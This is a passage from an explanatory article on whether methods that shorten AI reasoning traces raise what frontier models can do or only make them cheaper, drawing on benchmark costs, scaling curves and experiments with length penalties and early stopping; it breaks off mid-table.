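# Does making AI reasoning shorter raise what the best models can do, or only make them cheaper?

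## Reasoning tokens, what they cost, and what a capability frontier is

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate working before they give an answer. The working is often many times longer than the answer, and whoever runs the model pays for all of it. Equally capable models can write very different amounts. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Astra generated about 27,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable 5.1 generated about 78,000 and cost $7.63. Newer models have since passed both, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

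If Fable 5.1 could reach its 53 points with 27,000 tokens too, its users would save money. People who work on these models disagree about whether it would also let anyone do something they couldn't do before.

### What a reasoning model does with tokens

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that works through the task step by step. He cautions that the word "reasoning" doesn't imply that the model reasons as people do. Every token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so a longer trace gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep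 partial results.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a small model, Qwen-4B, with its thinking mode off and on, using the same weights. Turning thinking on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average response length from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. The accuracy gained per token varies with the task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks, found that reasoning tokens helped more on problems that need a sequence of inferences than on problems that mostly need recall or that models had nearly mastered.

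Computation spent when somebody uses a model, as opposed to when a developer trains it, goes by the name of test-time compute. Most commercial reasoning models now come with an effort setting, a control that makes the same model reason more or less (developers train it in, for instance by charging the model a small cost per token). Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three settings on 200 mathematics problems, which they had picked because models differ most in how many tokens they spend on them:

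| GPT-5.2 effort setting | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,003 | 41.5% |
| Medium | 15,683 | 63.0% |
| High | 19,541 | 66.0% |

Going from low to medium bought about 2 points of accuracy per extra thousand tokens. Going from medium to high bought about 0.8.

A trace also has to fit, along with the prompt and the answer, in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on a set of logic puzzles, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and output combined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first. It scored 75% using 14,416 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% using 6,232. For Gemini, the limit was a binding budget, meaning a limit on money, time or context that stops a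 user from using more compute when it would still raise the score.

Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, as Raschka describes it, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem and a program checks the result, for example a symbolic maths checker or a compiler with unit tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The program grades only the result, so the reward doesn't favour short traces unless the developer adds a length penalty, a deduction that grows with the length of the response.

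A rollout is one complete attempt during such training. In notes on Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, Raschka reports the developer's count of more than 30 million rollouts. The model generates each one token by token, so longer traces require more compute in training as well as in use.

A user can also take several attempts at one problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, four attempts give 59% and eight give 83%. This only helps if someone can recognise the correct attempt. Where no checker exists, the usual substitute is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Extra attempts don't help a majority vote if the model is right one time in five and makes the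 same mistake the other four times, because a large vote will almost always select the mistake.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a browser or a code editor and reading what comes back. Its trajectory is the whole sequence of model calls and tool uses in one task. On GDPval-AA v2, a test built from office tasks in 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for Astra and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra's rating on that test was about 45 points below that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns. So despite the tie in the overall index, Astra did worse than its predecessor on at least one kind of long task. Nobody has shown whether taking fewer turns caused the drop. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on 500 software problems and found that the ones that used more tokens generally solved more, though the number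 solved per token varied widely.

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a professional four hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model takes or how much the attempt costs.

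### Tokens, prices and compute

Token efficiency is how few generated tokens a model needs to reach a given score. People routinely mix it up with the price of each token and with the computation behind each token, and the three can move in different directions. Leaving input aside, the relations are simple:

- cost of an answer = tokens per answer × price per token
- compute for an answer = tokens per answer × compute per token

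When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it doubled the price per token over GPT-5.4, but the new model used about 40% fewer tokens, so the cost of running the whole index rose by about 20%, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic cut the price per token sharply for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model used 60% more tokens than Opus 4.1. The cost of running the index therefore fell by less than the price cut alone implied, from $3,100 to $1,500. A model with a lower token price can even cost more per question. Du and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model, at half the token price of the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family, wrote about three times as much, cost 57% more per question and was less accurate.

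Compute per token depends mainly on the size of the network. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it activates, plus an amount that grows with the text already in its context. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small activates 12 billion parameters, so it performs roughly 24 billion operations per token. Artificial Analysis reported in *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) that it scored 40 on the index, against 41 for Inkling, which activates more than three times as many parameters. A developer can therefore save a lot of compute by activating fewer parameters, without shortening any trace. For this reason, Kaiser and colleagues warn that generated tokens do not measure total compute.

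Input can also be too large to ignore. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* explains that the cost per task in the opening comparison covers input, stored input that the model reads again, reasoning and the answer. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 27,000 output tokens cost $1.35. If the token and cost averages weight the tests in the same way, well over half of the $3.26 was spent on something other than output, and halving the reasoning trace would have cut the total by about a fifth. The saving would be somewhat larger in agent tasks, where the model's output on one turn can become input on later turns.

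### Three meanings of the frontier

"The frontier" can mean the *ceiling*, meaning the best score that a model or training method approaches however much compute it gets. Researchers can only infer a ceiling from a flattening curve of score against compute, and GPT-5.2's three effort settings are too few points to locate one. On harder problems, the curve may not flatten in the range tried so far. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 solved 10 problems with 31,400 tokens on average at its second-highest effort setting and 15 with 37,100 at its highest. However, the lower setting ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding software, so effort may not account for the whole difference.

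It can also mean the *fixed-budget score*, the best score achievable with a given amount of tokens, money or time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this score by doing significantly better than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index while using roughly as many tokens, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

The *price of a fixed capability* is the lowest cost of reaching a stated score. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost about $4,800 to run on the full index. GPT-5.5 at medium effort got the same score for about $1,200 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for about $900, so the price of that score was about $900. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks this price over time, as the cost per task at fixed levels of capability.

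Charts of score against cost usually show a Pareto frontier, a line through the models and settings for which no other option scores higher without costing more or costs less without scoring lower. Reading up from a cost gives the best score available on that budget, and reading across from a score gives the lowest price for it. The top right end of the line is the best score anyone has paid for so far, so it is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

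The figures below are invented. They show one model before and after each of two techniques. Each technique halves the tokens the model needs to score 60%.

| Tokens allowed per answer | Before | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| 20,000 | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 40,000 | 70% | 70% | 65% |

Suppose a laboratory can use up to 40,000 tokens per answer. Technique A leaves both its score and the ceiling at 70%, but cuts the tokens needed to reach that score from 20,000 to 10,000. For a user limited to 10,000 tokens, A raises the score from 60% to 70%, because the limit was holding the score down. Technique B also raises that user's score, by 5 points, but it lowers the ceiling, so the model can no longer reach 70% with any number of tokens. A paper that reported only "same 60% score, half the tokens" would describe A and B equally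 well.

Efficiency ratios have a similar weakness, because they can rise while accuracy falls. Kaiser and colleagues measure efficiency as correct answers per thousand generated tokens. Qwen-4B scores about 0.27 with thinking off and 0.09 with thinking on. Turning thinking off triples its efficiency but lowers its accuracy by 24 points.

### Savings kept and savings spent

On a cost-only view, shorter traces save money but don't improve what the best models can do. Removing text from a trace adds no knowledge or skill to the weights. The developers of the strongest models can already run them at maximum effort, and if the score has levelled off by then, using the saved tokens for more reasoning won't raise it. Shorter traces then let more people afford the results that the best-funded users already had (an access effect) without improving the results those users get (no performance effect).

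The reinvestment view is that users and developers usually spend the savings from shorter reasoning on doing more. They can make more attempts. In the pass@k example above, halving the trace without changing p buys eight attempts for the price of four, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 59% to 83%. They can also let an agent work longer before its context window fills up. Developers can run more training rollouts per day on the same chips, which might produce a better model. On this view, some budget limits even the best models, because the hardest tasks can use all the compute anyone gives them.

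Released models fit both descriptions, which is partly why the disagreement lasts. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort it beat that score by 4.3 points and still used 48% fewer tokens. A customer could choose the lower bill or give up some of the savings for a higher score. But Opus 4.5 is a different model with different training, so the extra 4.3 points may have little to do with shorter reasoning. A cleaner test would shorten one model's reasoning traces, use the saved tokens, and check whether the result exceeds what the original could reach at any token budget.

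Some of the disagreement is only about what "capability" means. Du and colleagues treat token efficiency as a dimension of a model's intelligence, and write that solving problems more concisely demonstrates stronger reasoning. If capability is defined that way, solving the same problems with shorter traces always raises it. The question needs evidence only if capability means the problems a system can solve, with the budget stated separately.

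The answer matters to anyone who publishes a way to shorten traces. A researcher in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might find the internal signal that precedes needless re-checking of a finished answer, and show that damping it halves the trace without reducing accuracy. If the cost-only view is right, publishing this method makes existing abilities cheaper and more widespread, which may carry its own risks, but doesn't make the strongest systems more capable. If the reinvestment view is right, a developer can use the method in its next training run and its longest agent tasks, so publishing it increases what those systems can do, regardless of the researcher's intent. The size of the increase matters too. A researcher might accept one more point on a benchmark in exchange for a better understanding of how models work, but object to a doubling of the time horizon.

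## When a saving in tokens becomes a gain in capability: the theory

Let P(C) be a model's score when it spends an amount of compute C on each task. C can be measured in tokens, arithmetic operations, money or time, as long as the unit stays the same. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, sorts the many existing metrics using the same kind of function from expenditure to score.

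Suppose a new method reaches every score with 1/e of the compute. Here e is only a name for the efficiency factor, so e = 2 means half the tokens. Whatever the old model could do with eC, the new one can do with C:

P_new(C) = P(eC)

On a chart with compute on the horizontal axis, the curve shifts left. If that axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies compute by ten, every point moves the same distance, log e, and the curve keeps its shape.

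Someone who goes on spending C gains P(eC) − P(C). To get a rough size for this, write x for log₁₀ C and g(x) for the score as a function of x. The gain is then g(x + log₁₀ e) − g(x), and if the curve is close to straight over that distance,

gain ≈ g′(x) × log₁₀ e

The gain is the local slope (in points per tenfold increase in compute) times the logarithm of the efficiency factor e. On a plateau the slope is zero, so the gain is zero however large e is.

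Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, on which the curve rises roughly 60 points per 100-fold increase in compute. That is about 30 points per tenfold increase. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, each doubling of compute adds about 9 points, and so does halving the tokens needed for the same reasoning.

| Tokens saved | e | Gain on the slope | Gain on the plateau |
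|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 3.7 points | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 9 points | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 18 points | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 points | 0 |

The gain depends on the ratio of the old trace length to the new one, not on the number of tokens removed. Cutting a trace from half its original length to a quarter helps as much as the first halving, although it removes half as many tokens. Near the top of the curve, the gain is limited by the remaining distance to the ceiling, so a model 4 points below its ceiling gains at most 4 points from any saving.

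The factor e has to be in the same unit as the budget, and the choice of unit can change the answer a lot. If the budget is money, halving the trace rarely gives e = 2. In the GPT-6 Astra example above, halving the reasoning would have cut the cost per task by about a fifth, which makes e = 1.25 and the gain about 3 points instead of 9. If the budget is arithmetic operations, e can be more than 2. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, points out that halving a long output more than halves its compute, because the compute per token grows with the text already in the context.

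The formula also assumes that a method saves the same fraction of tokens on every problem, which is probably untrue of many methods. For example, stopping a model from re-checking a finished answer saves tokens only on problems where the model has an answer. If the budget is a cap on each task, this doesn't help when the model reaches the cap while still searching for an answer. But when the budget is an average over many tasks, tokens saved on easy problems can be used on hard ones, which can raise the score.

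### How steep the measured curves are

The best published measurements I would rank as comparable across tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with far larger token budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one. The last column converts each gain to points per doubling of the budget, which is how much the score would rise in that range if the model needed half as many tokens for everything it does.

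| Test | Total tokens per attempt | Gain | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 points | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 points | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 points | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 points | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 points | 0.03 |

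None of these is close to 9 points. But the gains varied widely between models, and on FrontierMath the spread was almost as large as the average gain. The token totals also include input, so halving only the reasoning would gain less. And a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got credit if any was right, so these curves can't fall, even where a real user would have seen the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

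The slope also depends on how many tokens are already being used. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, although the curves for those tests look nearly flat at the highest token counts.

Unlike a percentage score, which has to flatten as it nears 100, a time horizon has no fixed upper limit. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon (at an 80% success rate) from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a power law holds between those budgets, its exponent is about 0.65. Halving the tokens needed for the same work would then lengthen the horizon at a fixed budget by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the horizon would require cutting those tokens to about a third. Two rough points are weak evidence for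 a power law, but they suggest that a saving worth a few points on a test could let models complete noticeably longer tasks.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) named the two ways of reading such a shift in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which is about the cost of training. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) arithmetic operations, where f_h describes the hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a describes the algorithms. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), so better chips or better algorithms raise the whole curve of performance against investment.

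The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, C/e instead of C in the notation above. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment C gives better performance, P(eC) instead of P(C).

Pilz and colleagues then consider three kinds of actor: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals. As efficiency improves, large investors are the first to train a model with a new capability. Companies can afford to do so later, and individuals later still, but by then the large investors have better models and so keep their lead.

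This result assumes that performance rises with each improvement at every budget, which rules out a plateau. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption and discuss performance ceilings. For instance, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains hardly help the leaders, while smaller actors catch up. The view that shorter reasoning only makes models cheaper amounts to the claim that leading developers are already near such a ceiling, where using reasoning tokens more efficiently hardly improves performance.

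The idea works differently when it is applied to using a model rather than training one. More training compute produces a different model, but more reasoning tokens pass through the same weights, so the gains from extra reasoning are likely to plateau sooner. Customers pay by the task and don't have to train anything. A mathematician with a grant might therefore spend more on one proof than a large developer spends on most of its queries, so the biggest company isn't necessarily the one spending the most per task. A developer also pays for reasoning on every task, and can use a saving to serve more tasks instead of spending more on each. Its choice depends partly on what customers will pay. When the shorter traces are training rollouts, the saving goes into training, and the original theoretical model applies directly.

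The comparison between rich and poor developers carries over more easily. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one can spend only a tenth as much per task as the other. The poorer one scores 30 points less on the 30-point slope. If both adopt a published method that halves the tokens, both gain 9 points and the gap stays at 30. If the richer one is already on the plateau, only the poorer one gains.

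### Testing the "only cheaper" argument

Written out, the cost-only view has three premises:

1. The leading developer can already pay for all the tokens it wants.
2. Its score has flattened at the amount it spends.
3. Anything an efficiency gain would bring, the developer could also get by spending more.

They don't all have to hold. A flat curve is enough by itself, because then P(eC) = P(C). On a rising curve, the argument instead depends on the developer being able to buy eC tokens whenever it likes. Such a developer can already score P(eC), so a method that reaches the same score with C tokens only saves it money.

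The developer can obviously pay for the tokens a single exam question needs, but this is less obvious for longer tasks. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack from AISI, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. A billion tokens would cost $50,000 at Astra's price for output, although much of the total would be input, which is cheaper. A large developer can afford that for a demonstration, but probably not for every task its staff want to delegate. And if the curve keeps rising, a saving in tokens is useful at any budget.

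Whether the curve has flattened depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of each curve by comparing the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap. (The difference is also what a user limited to half the cap would gain if the model needed half as many tokens.) On HealthBench, all six models flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million, and so were all ten models on a set of short hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a model's curve may still be rising where its predecessor's had flattened. However, a model counted as "still improving" if it gained as little as 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, halving the tokens needed would add 0.3 points.

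In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose steeply with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off. Across the 19 open models they compared, this happened at low compute on school arithmetic and at much higher compute on competition problems. They conclude that extra reasoning can't make up for a model's basic limits. But each point on their charts is a different model or setting, so the levelling off shows the limit of what the available models had achieved, not what any one of them would do with more tokens.

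*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers a wider range of token budgets for agents. Four agent systems kept producing better solutions as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank at the larger budgets. For systems like these, a saving in tokens is less useful at the largest budgets, but it still helps.

The remaining premise, that money can replace efficiency, runs into limits of other kinds.

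Paying more doesn't enlarge an existing model's context window, but if the same reasoning takes half as many tokens, about twice as much fits. Developers can get around part of this limit with software. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier turns whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, which let them run attempts of up to 30 million tokens on models with windows as small as 200,000. The model still loses whatever the summaries leave out.

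Waiting time is harder to avoid. A model writes its tokens one after another, and the time this takes eventually becomes a bottleneck, as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (not the Brown who wrote with Pilz and Heim) notes in *RL for LLMs* (2026). At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, one chain of reasoning reaches about 8.6 million tokens in a day. A method that halves the tokens fits two days' reasoning into one. Developers can pay for somewhat faster hardware or for many parallel attempts, but Brown describes parallel attempts as a less efficient use of compute. In the AISI experiments, parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that changes as it goes. So for long projects, spending more is a poor substitute for getting through the steps faster.

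Chip supply limits a company's total computing more than it limits any single task. A big developer can always move more chips to one important job, but when all its chips are in use, it has to take them from customers or from training, and new data centres take a long time to build. A method that halves the tokens used across all its services would free chips immediately.

A training run combines these limits. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer waits for a batch of rollouts to finish before updating the model. More chips allow more rollouts per batch, but they don't make the longest one finish sooner. If a run has to end after eight weeks and each update takes 20 minutes, the developer can make about 4,000 updates. If shorter rollouts cut that time to 10 minutes, the developer can make about 8,000. Real systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same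 time, so the gain would be smaller. The extra updates help only if the model is still improving with training, which is the same question about slope with training compute in place of C.

So the argument that shorter reasoning only makes models cheaper seems right for short questions on which the best models have stopped improving. It is weakest for long tasks with a deadline, where scores are still rising and the steps have to be done one after another.

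### Four possible outcomes

A method that shortens traces can change the curve in different ways:

| Outcome | What happens to the curve | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper at the same score | It shifts left, and the user spends C/e | The old score for less |
| Better at the same budget | It shifts left, and the user still spends C | A higher score, unless the curve is flat |
| Higher ceiling | It levels off at a higher score | Scores that no budget could buy before |
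| Lower ceiling | It levels off at a lower score | Some old scores out of reach at any price |

The first two rows show the same shift, and the user decides how to use it. A shift alone can't raise the ceiling, because P(eC) and P(C) approach the same value as C grows without limit. A higher ceiling has to come from something else. The method might remove steps in which the model overturns correct answers, or the developer might use the shorter rollouts to train a better model. But to a user who can't go beyond some limit L, the shift looks just like a higher ceiling, because the best score they can reach rises from P(L) to P(eL).

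New models usually differ from earlier ones in more than one way. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations on six tests. Later models could solve more of the tasks in all six tests, but they used significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in only four of the tests. METR likewise says there is some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense. So the caution about Claude Opus 4.5 in the previous section applies to new releases generally.

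Efficiency ratios can hide a drop in the highest score a model can reach as easily as a drop in its current score. In the invented example in the previous section, Technique B scored 60% with 5,000 tokens per question, or about 8,300 tokens per correct answer. The original model scored 70% with 20,000 tokens per question, or about 28,600 per correct answer. By this measure B is more than three times as efficient, even though it can't reach 70% with any number of tokens.

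DatologyAI's comparison of small models that answer questions about images shows why the average score isn't enough either. Its own concise model was 69.1% accurate, against 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, and used a 35th as much compute per correct answer. Yet in every group of tasks, Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered more than a quarter of the questions that the concise model got wrong, so a user who cared about those questions would lose something by switching to the concise model. The two models were trained differently, so shorter output may not be the cause.

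### Reporting curves instead of single scores

Brown argues that developers and testers should report performance as a curve against compute. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he writes that single numbers obscure trends in both capability and safety, because performance increasingly depends on how much compute a model uses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2026 post in which he made the same case. It also reports his warning that raw token counts aren't comparable between models, since models split text differently and their tokens differ in cost and speed.

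AISI's results give this some support, because how fast the field appears to progress depends on the token budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's cybersecurity horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

The safety argument is that tests should reflect what a model's users could spend. Brown says that tests for dangerous capabilities typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. He wants testers to project the curve up to such budgets. He adds that capabilities which cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so expensive runs give early warning of what will soon be widely available. But the projection is shaky. Going from $100 to $10 million multiplies spending by 100,000, and at 30 points per tenfold increase, that would add 150 points to a score that can't go above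 100. The curve has to flatten at some point, and cheap runs may not show where.

Curves are also hard to measure. METR notes that an agent expecting to work for a week may plan differently from one expecting to work for a day, so its score partway through a long run can understate how well it would do with a short deadline. METR considers a single number good enough when extra spending hardly changes the score.

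A method that shortens reasoning may only save tokens, or it may also lower the model's maximum performance, as Technique B does. To tell which, researchers have to measure performance with and without the method at several token budgets, including one large enough that the original model has stopped improving.

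## Experiments that shorten the trace: what accuracy survives

Most experiments on shorter reasoning shorten a small model's traces and compare its single-attempt accuracy and average trace length before and after. The best results remove half to three quarters of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, and several experiments report that accuracy rose. Much of that rise comes from extra training or from a token limit that put the original model at a disadvantage. Accuracy falls mostly on hard problems.

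### Training a model to write less

The most common method adds a length penalty to reinforcement learning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this one:

P = λ × (L − L_target) / L_target

L is the length of a response, L_target is the median length of the correct responses to the same problem, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A response no longer than the target pays nothing. In the simplest version, the developer subtracts P from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With λ = 1 and a median of 4,000 tokens, two correct responses would earn:

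| Length of response | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 0 | 1 |
| 6,000 tokens | (6,000 − 4,000) / 4,000 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training compares the responses to each problem, so the model becomes more likely to write like the shorter correct ones. A correct response of 8,000 tokens would earn a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The median length also falls as the model gets more concise, so the pressure to shorten continues throughout training.

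Some developers vary the length penalty with the difficulty of the problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) scales it by the share of attempts that solve the problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the penalty weighs 16 times as heavily on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once or never.

Li and colleagues also vary the penalty within a response. They split the trace into chunks of about 350 tokens and measure how much each chunk raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Chunks that hardly raise it get most of the penalty. Only about 4% of chunks raised it a lot.

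Another approach is to sample many responses, keep short correct ones, and train the model to imitate them. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) offers this kind of filtering as a first stage, followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty on tokens written after the first correct answer. Filtering leaves each trace whole. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* instead tried training on traces with the apparently redundant tokens cut out, but this failed. The paper suggests that the cuts removed useful self-corrections, so the model had to imitate steps without seeing the reasons for them.

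Developers can also train one model to work at several lengths. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, according to Raschka. Thinking Machines' Inkling has an effort setting that ranges from 0 to just below 1. The company warns in its documentation, *Thinking effort*, that a higher number generally encourages more reasoning but doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response to a particular question.

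The crudest method is a hard token limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports results for Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, at four limits. The average in the table covers four sets of mathematics problems. The easiest is MATH-500, and the hardest is AIME, an American school competition that strong students find difficult.

| Token limit | Average of four sets | MATH-500 | AIME |
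|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 88.0% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| 16,000 | 77.3% | 95.2% | 56.7% |
| 8,000 | 60.2% | 83.0% | 16.7% |
| 4,000 | 42.8% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

At the lowest limit, every AIME attempt ran until the limit cut it off. The 0% score therefore shows that this model doesn't find a shorter solution unless its developers train it to, but one may still exist.

### Stopping when the model has its answer

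Early stopping ends the trace once the model seems to have settled on an answer, without changing the model's weights. The main difficulty is detecting when the model has settled.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, repeatedly add the marker that ends the reasoning and look at the model's probabilities for the next token. While the model is undecided, the probability tends to be spread over many tokens. They stop the trace when the spread stabilizes. This saved 12% to 22% of tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without reducing accuracy. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. If the model's probabilities are hidden, a small second model can supply them, and Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model this way to decide when to stop Claude 3.7.

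Interpretability researchers instead look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model's state from its activations. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes a probe on the network's final layer that detects when the final answer has already appeared. Researchers can train this probe without knowing whether the answer is correct, because a finished trace shows which answer the model eventually gave.

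Such probes can save more. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU is a favourable case, though, because many of its questions mostly need recall. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests a probe for the point after which the model's answer no longer changes. Stopping at the first sign of that point saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of full accuracy, while a more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), probes on Qwen3-4B saved 500 tokens per question with less than a 2% drop in accuracy, but saving 1,000 tokens on numerical questions lowered accuracy by about 4%.

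The papers use different models and tests, so the figures don't show that reading activations beats reading output probabilities. Probes don't always transfer well to other tasks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that a probe trained on MATH-500 saved only 6% of tokens on a set of logic puzzles, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

These methods only read the model's activations. Steering would change them as the model writes, for example by weakening the signal that precedes a needless check. In principle, steering could also shorten the search for an answer, whereas early stopping can only remove what the model writes after finding it.

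The slope from the previous section, about 3.5 points on FrontierMath for each doubling of the token budget, gives a rough idea of whether early stopping helps a user with a fixed budget. On that slope, the cautious setting's 26% saving, an efficiency factor of 1.35, would add about 1.5 points if the user spent the saved tokens on more reasoning. If the model scores 80% with its full trace, keeping 98% of that accuracy loses 1.6 points, so the gain and loss roughly cancel. The faster setting gains about 2.5 points and loses 8.8. The slope comes from stronger models on a different test, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but they suggest that a small loss of accuracy can cancel most of the gain from reusing the saved tokens. Where more tokens no longer raise the score, early stopping would only reduce the user's bill, at some loss of accuracy.

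Checking whether the model has reached an answer also uses tokens. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) separates gross savings, which count only the tokens removed from the trace, from net savings, which also count the tokens written by the checks. In its most frequent set of checks, the model gives a trial answer of up to 32 tokens after every 64 tokens of reasoning. If the method stops an 8,000-token trace at 5,000 tokens, the gross saving is 37.5%, but the 78 trial answers can add almost 2,500 tokens, which reduces the net saving to about 6%. The paper also argues that it isn't safe to stop just because successive trial answers agree.

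*SpecExit* (2025) argues that asking for trial answers takes extra computation, so shorter traces don't always mean shorter waits. It uses activations instead, since the model computes those anyway.

One poor result for early stopping also needs caution. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that DEER, a method that stops once the model is confident enough in a trial answer, cut the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 40.7% to 16.0%. With DEER, the model solved none of the problems from AMC, a school competition, but 13.3% of those from AIME, a harder one. That looks more like a fault in the set-up than the usual loss of accuracy from stopping early.

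### Where accuracy held or rose

The main method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* uses the model's confidence in each token to estimate which parts of a trace matter. During training, it penalises the other parts once a response exceeds a limit, which gets tighter over time. The results for five small models, averaged over the same four sets of problems, were:

| Model | Before training | After training |
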